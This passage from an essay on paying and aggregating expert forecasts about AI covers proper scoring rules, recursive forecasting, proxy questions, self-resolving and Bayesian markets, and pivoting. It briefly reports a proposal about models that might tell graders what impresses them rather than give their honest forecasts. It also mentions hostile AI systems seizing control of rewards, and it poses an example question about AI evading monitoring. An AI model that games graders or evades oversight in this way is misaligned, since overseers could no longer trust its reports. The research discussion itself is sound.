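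Paying people by this score, rather than just ranking them, would also lead forecasters who can choose their questions to pick the ones least likely to settle soon. An honest and well-calibrated forecaster who says 30% has an average penalty of 0.21 when the question settles, because outcomes are always 0 or 1. While the question is open and the panel says 40%, her penalty is only 0.01. The sponsor therefore has to give everyone the same list of questions, or compare each forecaster only with others who answered the same ones.

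Payments can also combine the two kinds of score for one forecaster. Mandal, Radanovic and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tried a mixture of a proper scoring rule and correlated agreement, one of the peer prediction designs that score many questions together. Lehmann sets the results aside, partly because the participants' accuracy was poor. Another reason is that the researchers compared participants' reports with average forecasts from an earlier tournament, whose members had earned rewards for accuracy, rather than with each other. The participants therefore could not converge on a convenient false answer, because the people they had to match had already answered honestly. Lehmann also finds it unclear what the researchers told participants and whether the participants understood it.

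Paying for a mixture of agreement and accuracy might still work despite these objections, since a failed test doesn't show that it can't. But the delay makes the accuracy payment worth less. If the sponsor promises 250 dollars for agreement now and 250 dollars for accuracy in ten years, the second payment is worth about 116 dollars today at the 8% discount rate used earlier. Agreement then makes up 68% of the total value rather than half. If there is also an even chance that the question never resolves, agreement makes up 81%.

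### Checking a few questions at random

A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the sponsor checks only some of the forecasts, as long as a forecaster cannot tell which ones it will check. In Lehmann's example, a sponsor wants to know whether ten scientific studies would hold up if repeated, but needs only enough money to repeat one of them.

Many questions about present AI systems can be answered, but only at great expense. Finding out whether a given model can complete a given month-long research project, for example, might take a team of engineers and a lot of computing time. A sponsor could ask for forecasts on twenty projects, draw one by lot after everyone has answered, and run only that trial. Raising the prize on the drawn project from 500 to 10,000 dollars would give forecasters the same incentives as running all twenty trials with a 500-dollar prize on each. A day of research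 that cuts a forecaster's expected penalty on one project by 0.04 would still be worth 20 dollars on average, because she has a one-in-twenty chance of collecting 400.

But her pay now depends on a single trial. If she gave the drawn project a 30% chance, she receives 9,100 dollars if the model fails and 5,100 if it succeeds. If she had answered 50% for every project, she would have received 7,500 dollars either way. Someone who dislikes risk will move her forecasts toward 50%, so the sponsor may prefer to run several cheaper trials.

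The draw must also be independent of the outcome. Suppose the engineers are twice as likely to go ahead with a trial if the model would succeed than if it would fail, perhaps because they see early signs of failure and decide to save the money. This has the same effect as paying forecasters on settlement when a yes settles sooner than a no. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 30% would maximize their expected pay by reporting 46%.

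Experts know that a question about 2040 can't be resolved this year, even if it is chosen at random for checking. Random checking therefore helps with questions that are expensive to answer, but only indirectly with distant ones. The sponsor could choose one of its long-run questions at random, commission a research group to study it for several weeks, and score the panel against the group's conclusion. That would give experts a reason to think carefully about every question. But they would be forecasting the conclusion of a review, and the reviewers may well make the same mistake as the panel.

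### Forecasting the next forecast

A sponsor can also replace one long wait with a series of shorter ones. Each year, it asks experts to predict what the forecast for 2036 will be a year later, and pays them when that later forecast comes in. Only payment for the last forecast in the chain has to wait for the outcome itself.

In *Recursive forecasting*, a post published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research in April 2026, Arun proposes such a chain for forecasts made by AI models. Arun is concerned about a model trained only with rewards that came soon after its answers. Such a model might forecast next week carefully, because its developers could check those forecasts during training. But when asked about three months ahead, it might give whatever answer would most impress a grader today, even if it could make a better forecast.

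Arun's example is an election on November 7. On August 7 the developers ask the model to predict the answer it will give in September, when they will ask it to predict its October answer. On September 7 they ask for that prediction and use it to reward the August forecast. On October 7 they ask who will win and use the answer to reward the September forecast. They use the election result to reward the October forecast.

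The reasoning starts at the end. In October, the model earns most by giving its honest probability. In September, it earns most by giving the probability it expects to give in October. A forecaster with consistent beliefs cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction, because she would then change it now, so the September answer is honest too. If $p_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, $E_t$ is the expectation at that step and $y$ is the outcome at step $T$, then

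$$p_{T-1}=E_{T-1}[y],\qquad p_t=E_t[p_{t+1}]\;\Rightarrow\; p_t=E_t[y].$$

A chain of forecasts must end in a real outcome. Arun points out that without one, the model could give any forecasts as long as they agreed with one another. A chain is therefore no use for a question that will never resolve. It also doesn't work for a catastrophe in which hostile AI systems take control of the rewards, since the model might give whatever forecasts those systems would reward.

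Errors can also build up along the chain. If each forecast is two percentage points higher than the model expects the next one to be, the first forecast in a chain of ten is 20 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, because each biased forecast misses the next one and so reduces the model's reward. The model must also believe that the developers will give the promised reward, and its forecasts must not influence the event. Arun reports no test of the proposal.

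Arun's argument concerns a model that cares only about its next reward. Human experts also care about later payments, so the scheme fails if each expert has to predict her own next forecast. Suppose an expert said 30% last year and now believes 50%, and the outcome will be known next year. If she reports 50%, her penalty is 0.04 for last year's forecast and an expected 0.25 for this one, a total of 0.29. If she reports 40%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.26, a total of 0.27. With squared penalties, she does best to split the revision equally over all the remaining payments. If there were ten, she would move only from 30% to 32%, and the sponsor would hardly notice that her view had changed.

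Paying her for how close she comes to other people's next forecast solves this, since she no longer controls both numbers. Her best answer again depends on what those people will know, but the delay now gives her evidence time to become public. Evidence that stays secret for years would still earn her nothing. Maya, whose company's trial raised her belief from 40% to 57%, should still say 40% if she has to match uninformed colleagues today. If she has to match next year's panel, and there is an 80% chance that the trial will be public by then, she should say about 54%, assuming no other news.

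A chain also gives forecasters some reward for noticing an error the rest of the panel shares. Suppose the panel puts a milestone at 60% and one member thinks 20% is right. If she expects the coming year's events to correct half the panel's mistake, her best report is 40%, because the chain pays her for matching next year's panel. If she were paid for matching today's panel, she would report 60%. But the reward depends on the error coming to light gradually. If nothing before 2036 would change the panel's mind, her best report repeats the panel's mistake every year until the last.

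### Finding near questions that say something about distant ones

A question that resolves soon is worth asking as a proxy for a distant one only if its answer would change what people believe about the distant one. Karger and colleagues, writing about existential risk, call such proxies "elusive". Tereick, one of the designers of choice-matching, has tried to define a good proxy more exactly in *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, a talk he presented as a collection of unfinished ideas. His example of a distant question is whether AI will have superhuman abilities on a broad range of mental tasks in fifty years. A possible proxy is whether an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within five years.

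Tereick borrows two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the chance that the near event happens if the distant one will, and specificity is the chance that the near event does not happen if the distant one won't. It is easy to write a question that scores high on one measure if it can score low on the other. The question "Will AI have broad superhuman abilities in five years?" has perfect specificity, but the sponsor would learn almost nothing about the next fifty years from a no.

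Suppose forecasters give a near event a 50% chance, and a distant event a 60% chance if the near one happens and 20% if it doesn't, or 40% overall. These forecasts imply a 75% chance that the near event happens if the distant one does (the sensitivity), and a 67% chance that it doesn't happen if the distant one doesn't (the specificity). Under a logarithmic score, learning the near outcome would remove about 13% of the uncertainty about the distant one, on average. Tereick suggests paying question writers according to this reduction, which the sponsor can calculate as soon as the forecasts are in. A sponsor might instead pay for questions whose answers would bring forecasters' estimates closer together.

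He would have specialists write the questions and skilled forecasters estimate the probabilities. Specialists can think of possibilities that generalists would miss, such as a technical sign of progress that few people outside a laboratory have heard of. Estimating the probability of a possibility someone else has described is a different skill.

To give forecasters a reason to take care over the conditional probabilities, Tereick uses a version of the divergence-based truth serum. The sponsor scores each forecaster on the near event in the usual way, then picks two of her colleagues at random and checks whose near forecast was closer to hers. If the other colleague agrees with her more about the distant event, the sponsor penalizes her. This assumes that some underlying fact, such as the physical limits of computing, shapes both events and everyone's evidence about them. An expert who expects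 fast progress on tests but slow progress in the laboratory would again be at a disadvantage.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar division of labor in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters. They asked each person to name events that the person thought had at least a 10% chance of happening and that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. In the resulting diagram, called a conditional tree, each event has a yes branch and a no branch, with a new estimate for each. The interviews produced 75 questions precise enough to settle.

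After the interviews, eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

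Even so, most of these questions were not very informative. On a scale where 100% is the most a forecaster could learn from a question, the best one scored 6.3%. It asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and governments would respond ineffectively. One of the runners-up, at 3.6%, asked whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The best of the popular platform questions scored 0.3%.

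Such warning signs are a poor basis for choice-matching. The near events that would change minds most are often ones that hardly anyone expects, so forecasters' probabilities for them differ little. If people who expect a catastrophe give a warning sign an 8% chance and everyone else gives it 2%, answering the distant question honestly is worth only 90 cents in the earlier example.

The comparison rests on eight people, all relatively skeptical about the risk, who made some of these difficult forecasts very quickly. Nobody knows yet whether they will change their minds as they said they would, because the earliest questions run to 2030. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check. They say the method's main drawback is its cost, and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

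### AI benchmarks do not last

When Tereick gave his talk, AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed like a sensible topic for a five-year question. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025, well before the five years were up, that its AI had achieved a gold-medal score. People continued to disagree about what would happen over the next fifty years.

Benchmark scores can also jump from one model to the next. According to TNW's article on the two harnesses, one OpenAI model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and a later one scored 62.7% with the same harness.

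Choice-matching needs a near question on which people with different views of the distant future disagree. Whether any model would soon pass 50% might have been such a question before the second of those models came out, but that model's release settled it. A question can also lose most of its value before it resolves. Once believers in early automation say 99% and skeptics say 97%, an expert gains only ten cents by answering honestly about 2035. A sponsor who pays annually may have to find a new test every year and work out again how it relates to the distant question.

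Benchmarks can also fail before models reach the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether models could fix faults in real software. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and concluded that at least 59.4% of them, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

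If models have already seen some of a benchmark's answers, an expert who forecasts whether a model will pass 90% on it is betting partly on how many answers have leaked. This is worse for the sponsor than an ordinary wrong forecast, because someone with good judgment about AI research could lose money to someone who knew about the leaks. A short-term question about a benchmark should at least specify the version and what happens if the benchmark's makers correct or withdraw it.

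Questions about what people do with AI systems, such as what share of a named laboratory's research projects AI systems carry out without help, may stay useful longer than questions about tests. They are closer to what the sponsor wants to know about 2035, and a model can't reach the top of the scale by having seen the answers. But they depend on records that companies keep private, and employees on the panel could forecast their own employer's figures much better than anyone else. A sponsor would have to weigh these employees' advantage against the short useful life of a public benchmark, which every expert can read.

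## Markets that pay out without an outcome

Linking a distant question to a near one works only if the sponsor can find a related near question. A self-resolving market doesn't need one, because it pays forecasters according to its own final forecast. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so people who know something can profit by moving the price toward the truth. In a self-resolving market, the contract pays 50 cents if the market's final forecast is 50%, whether or not the event later happens.

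### How the market works

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which experts report one at a time. Each expert sees all the earlier reports and gives a single probability. After each report, the market has a small fixed chance of closing, such as one in 30. The last few experts, including the final one, receive a flat fee, and the final report determines everyone else's pay.

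The other experts earn money by moving the forecast toward the last report. If the forecast stood at $f_0$, an expert changed it to $f$, and the last report was $g$, she receives

$$g\log\frac{f}{f_0}+(1-g)\log\frac{1-f}{1-f_0}.$$

Each expert is paid for how much her forecast improves on the previous one's logarithmic score, using the market's last report in place of the outcome. Suppose the sponsor pays $500 per point and an expert moves the forecast from 30% to 40%. If the last report is 50%, she earns about 0.067 points, or $33. If it is 30%, she loses about 0.022 points, or $11. An expert who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing.

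The sponsor's total cost is capped, however many experts take part. If one expert moves the forecast up and the next moves it back, their payments cancel, so the scored experts together earn only what one person would have earned by moving the forecast from its starting point to where the last scored expert left it. If the forecast starts at 50%, that is at most 0.69 points, or 347 dollars.

But this leaves little for each expert. The sponsor would have to pay at least 35,000 dollars per point to cover a day's research, worth 1,000 dollars, for each of 24 scored experts, and the early experts would still collect most of the money. Suppose each expert's private evidence points to the correct answer 70% of the time. The first expert, who starts from a forecast of 50%, then expects to earn 0.082 points for reporting what she found, while an expert who arrives when the forecast is already 95%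 expects only 0.016.

### Why the last report can stand in for the truth

In that example, the first expert reports 70% if her evidence points to yes. The second can work out from her report what she found. If his own evidence also points to yes, he reports 84%, and if it points to no, he moves the forecast back to 50%. Each report therefore adds one expert's evidence to all the evidence before it, which an average of separate forecasts does not do. After 20 reports, the forecast will usually be close to 100% if the answer is yes and close to 0% if it is no.

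The first expert cannot predict which way later evidence will move the forecast. If she honestly reports 70% and the others believe her, she therefore expects the last report to be 70% on average. She expects to be paid the most when her report equals the average she expects for the last report, so honesty looks like her best choice.

However, an earlier expert can also influence the last report by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first expert's evidence will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. The second and last expert knows almost nothing. If the first expert believes 49% and says so, she earns practically nothing. If she instead says 99%, the second expert believes her and also reports about 99%, and the first expert earns 0.64 points.

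The remedy is to score each expert against someone who reports much later, after enough other people have added evidence to outweigh a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly and believe the earlier reports. They assume that all experts share a known prior, reason perfectly from the evidence and care only about their average earnings. Different evidence must lead to different reports, so that later experts can work out what earlier ones saw. Each expert's evidence must be informative but not close to conclusive, and it must be independent of the other experts' evidence given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions to guarantee honesty.

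The proof also gives a number of later reports, $k$, that is sufficient:

$$k>\frac{1}{-\log(1-\delta)}\,\log\frac{L\,(e^{L}-e^{-L})}{8\,(\tau\eta(1-\eta))^2},\qquad L=\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the smallest chance of any piece of evidence under either answer, $\delta$ measures how well the least informed expert's evidence separates yes from no, and $\tau$ measures how far apart an expert's possible findings are. When everyone's evidence is right 70% of the time, the formula gives six, so a panel of 30 could pay six experts a flat fee and score the other 24.

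Making honesty pay is much harder when one expert knows more than the rest. Suppose Maya's evidence is right 80% of the time and her colleagues' only 55%. The formula then requires 238 later reports. This is a cautious bound, but even the number actually needed is too large for a small panel. Suppose the forecast is at 10% and Maya's evidence points to no, so her honest report is 3%. If she pretends that her evidence points to yes, she raises the forecast to 31%, and her colleagues' evidence is too weak to bring it back down quickly. With 20 colleagues still to report, she would expect 52 dollars for lying and 20 for honesty. Honesty would pay better only if about 48 or more colleagues reported after her.

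### Closing at random

Because the market closes at a random time, experts don't know who will trade last. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using such markets inside a larger scheme, calls the last trader extremely powerful and treats the unpredictable closing time as the safeguard. It also expects difficulties in a market that anyone can join. A sponsor can avoid those difficulties by inviting the experts, but some of them may care about the published forecast for reasons of their own. Although the flat fee gives the last expert no new reason to lie, she may still lie to influence that forecast.

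Random closing is also wasteful on a small panel. If the chance of closing after each report is one in 30, the market collects 30 reports on average, but it has an 18% chance of closing within the first six, in which case the sponsor scores nobody, and a 40% chance of closing within the first 15. The sponsor could pay the remaining experts a flat fee, but they would then have no financial reason to do research.

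Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a sponsor with a few forecasters it trusts can put them at the end and skip the random draw, which seems better for a panel of this size. Averaging several of the last reports would also make everyone's pay depend less on one person's judgment.

### The bubble objection

An informed trader in an ordinary market can ignore the crowd, since the outcome will eventually prove her right. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, point out that a self-resolving market pays out without using the outcome, so she may have to follow misinformed traders if enough of them push the price the wrong way. Lehmann describes a market that pays its own closing price as a bubble, with no underlying value to constrain the price.

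Srinivasan and colleagues argue that later experts' evidence anchors the forecast, because the last expert to report knows more than those before her. They concede that everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium. But it pays nothing to anyone after the first expert, while honest experts earn something on average, so it is less tempting than the uninformative agreement that peer prediction can reward. If the sponsor scored each expert against whoever reported a fixed, even number of steps later, experts could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Scoring everyone against the same last report prevents this.

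This answer works only if the experts' mistakes are independent. If several companies' internal trials mislead their employees in the same way, the later reports will repeat the error. Suppose the forecast stands at 85% and one expert has good reason to believe it should be 20%. If she reports 20% and the later experts return to 85%, she loses 489 dollars. If she convinces them and the last report is 20%, she gains 525 dollars. She breaks even if the last report is 54%.

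In such a market, a dissenter can profit by persuading others. She can't do this when the sponsor pays her for how close her forecast is to those of a panel that never sees it. But it is hard to persuade anyone with a single number. *From prediction markets to interpretable collective intelligence* (Osipov, 2022) outlines a play-money market that would also reward experts for exchanging information directly. On an AI panel, a written explanation beside each forecast might serve some of the same purpose.

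Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams reply differently to the objection. They argue that to do well, traders must guess what the others will base their bets on, and the question itself is the only thing all of them are sure to notice. Traders will therefore take the question at face value and bet on what they believe. The comparison is with the stock market, where people buy shares to resell them but still look at the company's business. That comparison is too favorable to self-resolving markets, because a share also entitles its owner to any dividends. AI experts would also notice more than the question. They all know the published charts and the forecasts on public platforms, and could all settle on a number from either.

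### Tests of self-resolving markets

The experiments so far have tested simpler self-resolving markets, in which people traded on a price and that price determined their pay. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran one with six participants. Trading looked very similar in the self-resolving and ordinary markets, but they acknowledge that six people are too few for statistical conclusions.

*Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared several ways of paying traders. As Lehmann describes the experiment, 78 people traded in four groups. One group used an ordinary market, and the other three used self-resolving markets, which paid the closing price at a random time, the closing price at a fixed time, or the average price weighted by trading volume. All three self-resolving markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one. But they also did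 no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would have had a 36% chance of beating even the ordinary market. If the traders knew nothing useful, the experiment could not show whether these markets draw out what traders know.

The most favorable result comes from a randomized trial in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* (2020), which found self-resolving and ordinary markets practically equal in accuracy. Participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Each privately saw some draws and watched the market price, and the best trader won a small bonus. Lehmann notes that strikingly few participants passed the comprehension check, so many of them may not have realized that the urn's contents would not affect their pay. They would then have traded as in an ordinary market, and the equal accuracy would be weak evidence about the incentives of self-resolving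 markets.

Estimating the contents of an urn also fits the theory much better than forecasting AI does. Each draw is independent evidence about a fixed number, and participants have no published chart they could use to predict each other's final estimates. Neither trial included a group paid a flat fee, the cheapest alternative, so the trials cannot show that self-resolving markets work better than that.

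Organizers have also closed an ordinary market this way. In the Many Labs 2 project, psychologists traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The repetitions took much longer than planned, so the organizers paid out at the final prices. Lehmann reports that the market predicted 75% of the results correctly and that no trader objected. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their pay, so this is evidence about an ordinary market. If a sponsor paid a panel this way once, the panel might not expect real results to decide its pay the next time.

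Lehmann suggests setting up self-resolving markets on existing play-money platforms, where experienced traders could try to manipulate them. This would still be an inexpensive test, but a harder one than a ten-minute online experiment.

### Bayesian markets

The economist Aurélien Baillon proposed a simpler kind of market, the Bayesian market, in 2017. As Lehmann explains it, experts answer a yes-or-no question by buying or selling an asset whose value is the share of people who buy. If 60% buy, it is worth 60 cents. The experts trade only with the sponsor, who sets the price.

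Suppose a sponsor asks whether AI systems will be able to evade human monitoring by 2035, and the panel starts at even odds. If the answer is yes, 40% of experts will already have seen a warning sign in their own work. If it is no, 10% will have seen something that looks like one. An expert who has seen a sign is 80% confident that the answer is yes and expects 34% of the panel to have seen one. An expert who hasn't seen a sign expects 22%. If the sponsor sets the price at 25 cents, the first expert expects to gain nine cents by buying, and the second expects to gain three cents by selling. Each does best by acting on her own evidence, as long as the others do too.

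Experts only have to decide whether more or fewer than 25% of their colleagues will buy, which is easier to explain than the Bayesian truth serum. But the sponsor has to choose a price between 22 and 34 cents. Every expert would want to sell at 40 cents and buy at 15 cents, so the sponsor would learn nothing at either price. To choose well, the sponsor needs a good guess at what the experts already believe, as in peer prediction.

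The market also gives only yes-or-no answers. To get a probability, the sponsor would have to ask whether the chance is at least 1%, at least 2% and so on. Lehmann considers a hundred such questions impractical. Five or six thresholds might be manageable, though the sponsor would need a suitable price for each.

*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) adapts the Bayesian market so that it also helps the sponsor combine the answers. The basic rule is to believe the side that makes money. In the monitoring example, if 40% of the panel buy at 25 cents, the buyers profit, so the sponsor should believe them even though most experts sold. A majority vote would give the wrong answer here, because most experts see no warning sign even when the danger is real.

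With 30 experts whose evidence is independent, the rule would miss a real danger about 4% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. Both rates depend heavily on that independence. If eight experts had all seen the same misleading demonstration, they alone would make the buyers win.

Baillon, Tereick and Wang offer each expert an individual price instead of a common one. According to Lehmann, this leaves each expert's incentives unchanged, and Baillon, Tereick and Wang claim that it makes the answers easier to combine. In their study, however, people in a Bayesian market answered no more truthfully than people without such an incentive. The rule for interpreting the answers may still be useful even if the payments do not make the answers more truthful.

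### Peer betting

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) extends the Bayesian market with a model that includes the cost of research, a preference for honesty and outside reasons to lie, all of which matter on AI questions. In the model, larger rewards make people more truthful, and outside reasons to lie make them do less research. A sponsor may therefore get less careful work from an expert with a stake in the answer, even if the bets lead her to answer truthfully.

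They also ran an experiment of a kind the field mostly lacks, and Lehmann describes it in detail. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of blue and yellow marbles the researchers had chosen. They knew the total number of each color and a little about what each box held. Before guessing, they could draw marbles from the chosen box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. One group received a flat fee, another bet on other participants' answers, and a third bet on the right box.

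People who bet on the right box did the most extra tasks, followed by people who bet on each other and then people on the flat fee. Extra work led to more accurate guesses. The researchers explained the payments completely and never suggested that honesty would pay, so such a suggestion cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that peer-based pay can motivate people to do research.

Drawing a marble is a small, well-defined task, though, and everyone can see that it helps. An AI expert has to decide which of many papers to read or experiments to run, and a day's work may turn up nothing. In a second study, peer betting led people to admit to 10% more violations of infectious disease guidance, which suggests that it can also help with embarrassing answers. But it also lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the study.

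### Choosing for a few dozen AI experts

In principle, a self-resolving market best suits a sponsor who wants a probability. Experts can build on each other's evidence, and the market produces a single forecast without a separate step to combine their answers. With a few dozen experts, ending the market with trusted forecasters makes better use of the panel than closing it at random. The market's weak point is an insider like Maya, whose claims few colleagues can correct. The sponsor could have insiders report first so that as many people as possible can respond to them, but in the example above even 30 later reports would not be enough. Letting the trusted forecasters examine her evidence themselves would help more.

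Peer betting suits questions about what experts have seen for themselves, such as whether a system at their own company has finished a month-long project. Everyone can answer at once, and no expert's report can sway the others. Peer betting is a poor way to get a date or a probability for 2040. But it is the only one of these designs that, in a trial, got people to do more work than a flat fee did. A sponsor whose main worry is that experts won't do the research therefore has more reason to start with peer betting than with a self-resolving market.

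## Combining forecasts when no track record exists

A self-resolving market ends with one forecast, but the other schemes leave the sponsor with a list of answers to combine. Nobody has a track record on AI in 2040, so the sponsor can't give more weight to the experts who have been right most often. The sponsor can still look for signs of knowledge in the answers themselves, by asking each expert what they expect the others to say or by comparing the experts' answers over many questions.

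### The mean and the median

In the earlier question about the year of an AI milestone, the published charts point to 2031. Suppose 30 experts have all seen the charts, and each also has private evidence as precise as the charts. The private evidence points to 2027 on average. Each expert honestly gives the charts half the weight, so the mean answer is 2029. Someone who could see all the evidence would count the charts once alongside 30 pieces of private evidence, and would answer 2027. The mean in effect counts the charts once for each expert, so asking 300 experts would not help.

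The median can be worse than the mean. If only ten of the 30 have private evidence, the other 20 answer 2031, so the median is 2031 whatever the ten have found. The mean at least moves to 2030.3. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) compared ways of combining answers on 12 sets of experimental data, and the median had a larger error than the mean on ten of them and a smaller one on only one. The median's advantage is that a few extreme answers barely affect it.

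Even without a track record, the mean of the experts' forecasts is at least as accurate on average, by squared error, as the forecast of an expert chosen at random, but this isn't guaranteed for the median. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted combination of its answers is more accurate than a randomly chosen member's answer. It also cites evidence that people who see each other's predictions give more similar answers, which can make the crowd less accurate. This could affect AI forecasts, because the experts who publish them have been reading each other's for years.

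### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy argue in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) that voting favors shallow, widely shared information over specialized knowledge that few people have. As in the Bayesian truth serum, they ask each person for an answer and a prediction of everyone else's answers. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted. On the earlier panel, 40% said yes and members had predicted 30%, so this "surprisingly popular" rule selects yes even though most of the panel said no.

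The podcast Data Skeptic explains the idea by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and can guess that many others will get it wrong. People who say yes have less reason to expect disagreement. Suppose 65% say yes and predict that 90% of people will say yes, while 35% say no and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is then about 87% yes, but only 65% said yes, so the rule correctly selects no.

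In the original studies, the rule gave the right answer more often than majority voting or weighting votes by confidence. Lehmann objects that neither is a standard way to combine forecasts. Wilkening and colleagues (2022) repeated the original work and got similar results, but in their own study the rule did not do significantly better than voting. It also did little better than simpler methods in three studies by Rutchick and colleagues (2020), though the participants barely beat chance, so they had little knowledge for any method to use.

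The rule also gives the sponsor a yes or a no instead of a probability. If yes is surprisingly common, more experts hold evidence for it than the panel expected. That is a reason to raise one's estimate, but not necessarily above 50%. The verdict, like the truth serum's payments, would switch to no if half the panel thought the field prone to hype and predicted 60% yes answers.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, extend the idea to numbers. They ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average forecast of everyone else. If $\bar f$ is the mean forecast and $\bar g$ is the mean guess about the others, their simplest correction, the minimal pivot, is

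$$\bar f+(\bar f-\bar g)=2\bar f-\bar g.$$

In the milestone example, each expert's own estimate lies halfway between the charts and her private evidence. She knows that her colleagues also give the charts half the weight, so she expects their average to lie halfway between the charts and her own estimate. The mean forecast is 2029, and the mean guess of the others' average is 2030. This gap shows that the private evidence favors earlier dates than the charts do. The minimal pivot moves the estimate one year earlier, to 2028, and halves the error.

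The right size for the step depends on how much influence private evidence has on the mean. Write $k$ for the share of experts who have private evidence, multiplied by the weight they give it. In the model that Rilling uses, with a large panel, the best estimate is

$$\bar f+\frac{1}{k}(\bar f-\bar g).$$

Here $k$ is a half, so the sponsor should take a double step, which gives 2027. But a sponsor does not know $k$. The minimal pivot uses the smallest step that could be right, which multiplies the error of the mean by $1-k$. Rilling's neutral pivot, $3\bar f-2\bar g$, always uses the double step, which multiplies the error by $1-2k$. Since $k$ lies between 0 and 1, the neutral pivot is never further from the truth than the mean, and Rilling proves that no larger fixed step guarantees this. If only ten of the 30 experts have private evidence, the minimal pivot gives 2029.8 and the neutral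 pivot 2029.2, compared with 2030.3 for the mean.

The table shows how much each correction reduced the error of the mean in Rilling's comparison.

| Task | People per question | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone has private flips | 46–125 | 29% | 30% |
| Biased coins, some have private flips | 46–125 | 16% | 27% |
| Biased coins, some share the same extra flips | 46–125 | 8% | 8% |
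| Trivia questions (five sets) | 89–95 | 4–14% | 8–25% |
| Grocery prices | 49 | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 68–107 | 5% | 9% |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 48–165 | 2% | 3% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 48–165 | 1% | 1% |

The gains are largest for coins, where the experimenters gave people evidence that matched the theory, and smallest for basketball, the only real forecasting task in the table. Palley and Soll's basketball study also found a gain of only about 1%. Lehmann notes that the participants in that study knew little. Their average Brier score was 0.232, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. AI specialists may know more about their subject, which would give pivoting more information to use.

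Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, found less benefit from the minimal pivot. On seven datasets from MIT with 20 to 51 people each, its average Brier score was 0.211, slightly worse than the plain mean's 0.205. It improved on the mean in four datasets and did worse in three, including the two smallest.

A small panel is a problem because pivoting magnifies errors in the experts' guesses about their colleagues. Suppose 25 experts guess their colleagues' average date, and each guess is typically five years off in a random direction. The mean guess is then typically one year off, and the neutral pivot doubles that to two years, which is as large as the error it was meant to remove in the example. Adding more experts will not help if they misjudge their colleagues in the same direction.

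Small probabilities cause another difficulty. If a panel gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance on average and expects colleagues to say 5%, the neutral pivot gives minus 1%. Rilling replaces such results with the nearest possible probability, which is zero here. That zero does not mean a catastrophe is impossible. In Palley and Soll's first coin experiment, pivoting also helped least when the coin strongly favored one side. People's forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts both leaned toward 50%, perhaps because some people assumed that coins are fair.

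Finally, pivoting works badly when experts are paid for being close to other forecasters. In the milestone example, if nine-tenths of each expert's payoff depends on matching her peers, the mean forecast moves to 2030.6 and the mean guess about others to 2030.8. Even the neutral pivot then gives 2030.3, because the experts have withheld most of the evidence it relies on. It would be better to pay a flat fee for the forecast and a bonus for the guess about others. The sponsor can check that guess as soon as all the experts have answered, so an ordinary proper scoring rule can determine the bonus.

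### Correlated agreement

A sponsor with many questions can look for the people whose answers track the truth best and give their forecasts more weight. Liu and Helmbold (2019), in *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction*, point out that the obvious way to find them, comparing each person with the majority, favors those who most often repeat the majority's view.

Correlated agreement, the multi-question design that Mandal and colleagues used in their mixed payments, instead scores two experts by how often their answers match on the same question minus how often they match across different questions. Two experts who match 80% of the time on the same question and 60% of the time across different ones score 0.20.

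More exactly, let $d_{uv}$ be the share of questions on which the first expert answers $u$ and the second answers $v$, and let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be how often each gives those answers overall. The sponsor calculates

$$\delta_{uv}=d_{uv}-d_u d_v$$

for each pair of answers and adds up the positive values. With yes-or-no answers, an expert who always contradicts a well-informed colleague gets as high a score as one who always agrees, so the sponsor has to check for people who are reliably wrong. To apply the method to probabilities, Wang and colleagues treat a forecast of 70% as a yes 70% of the time.

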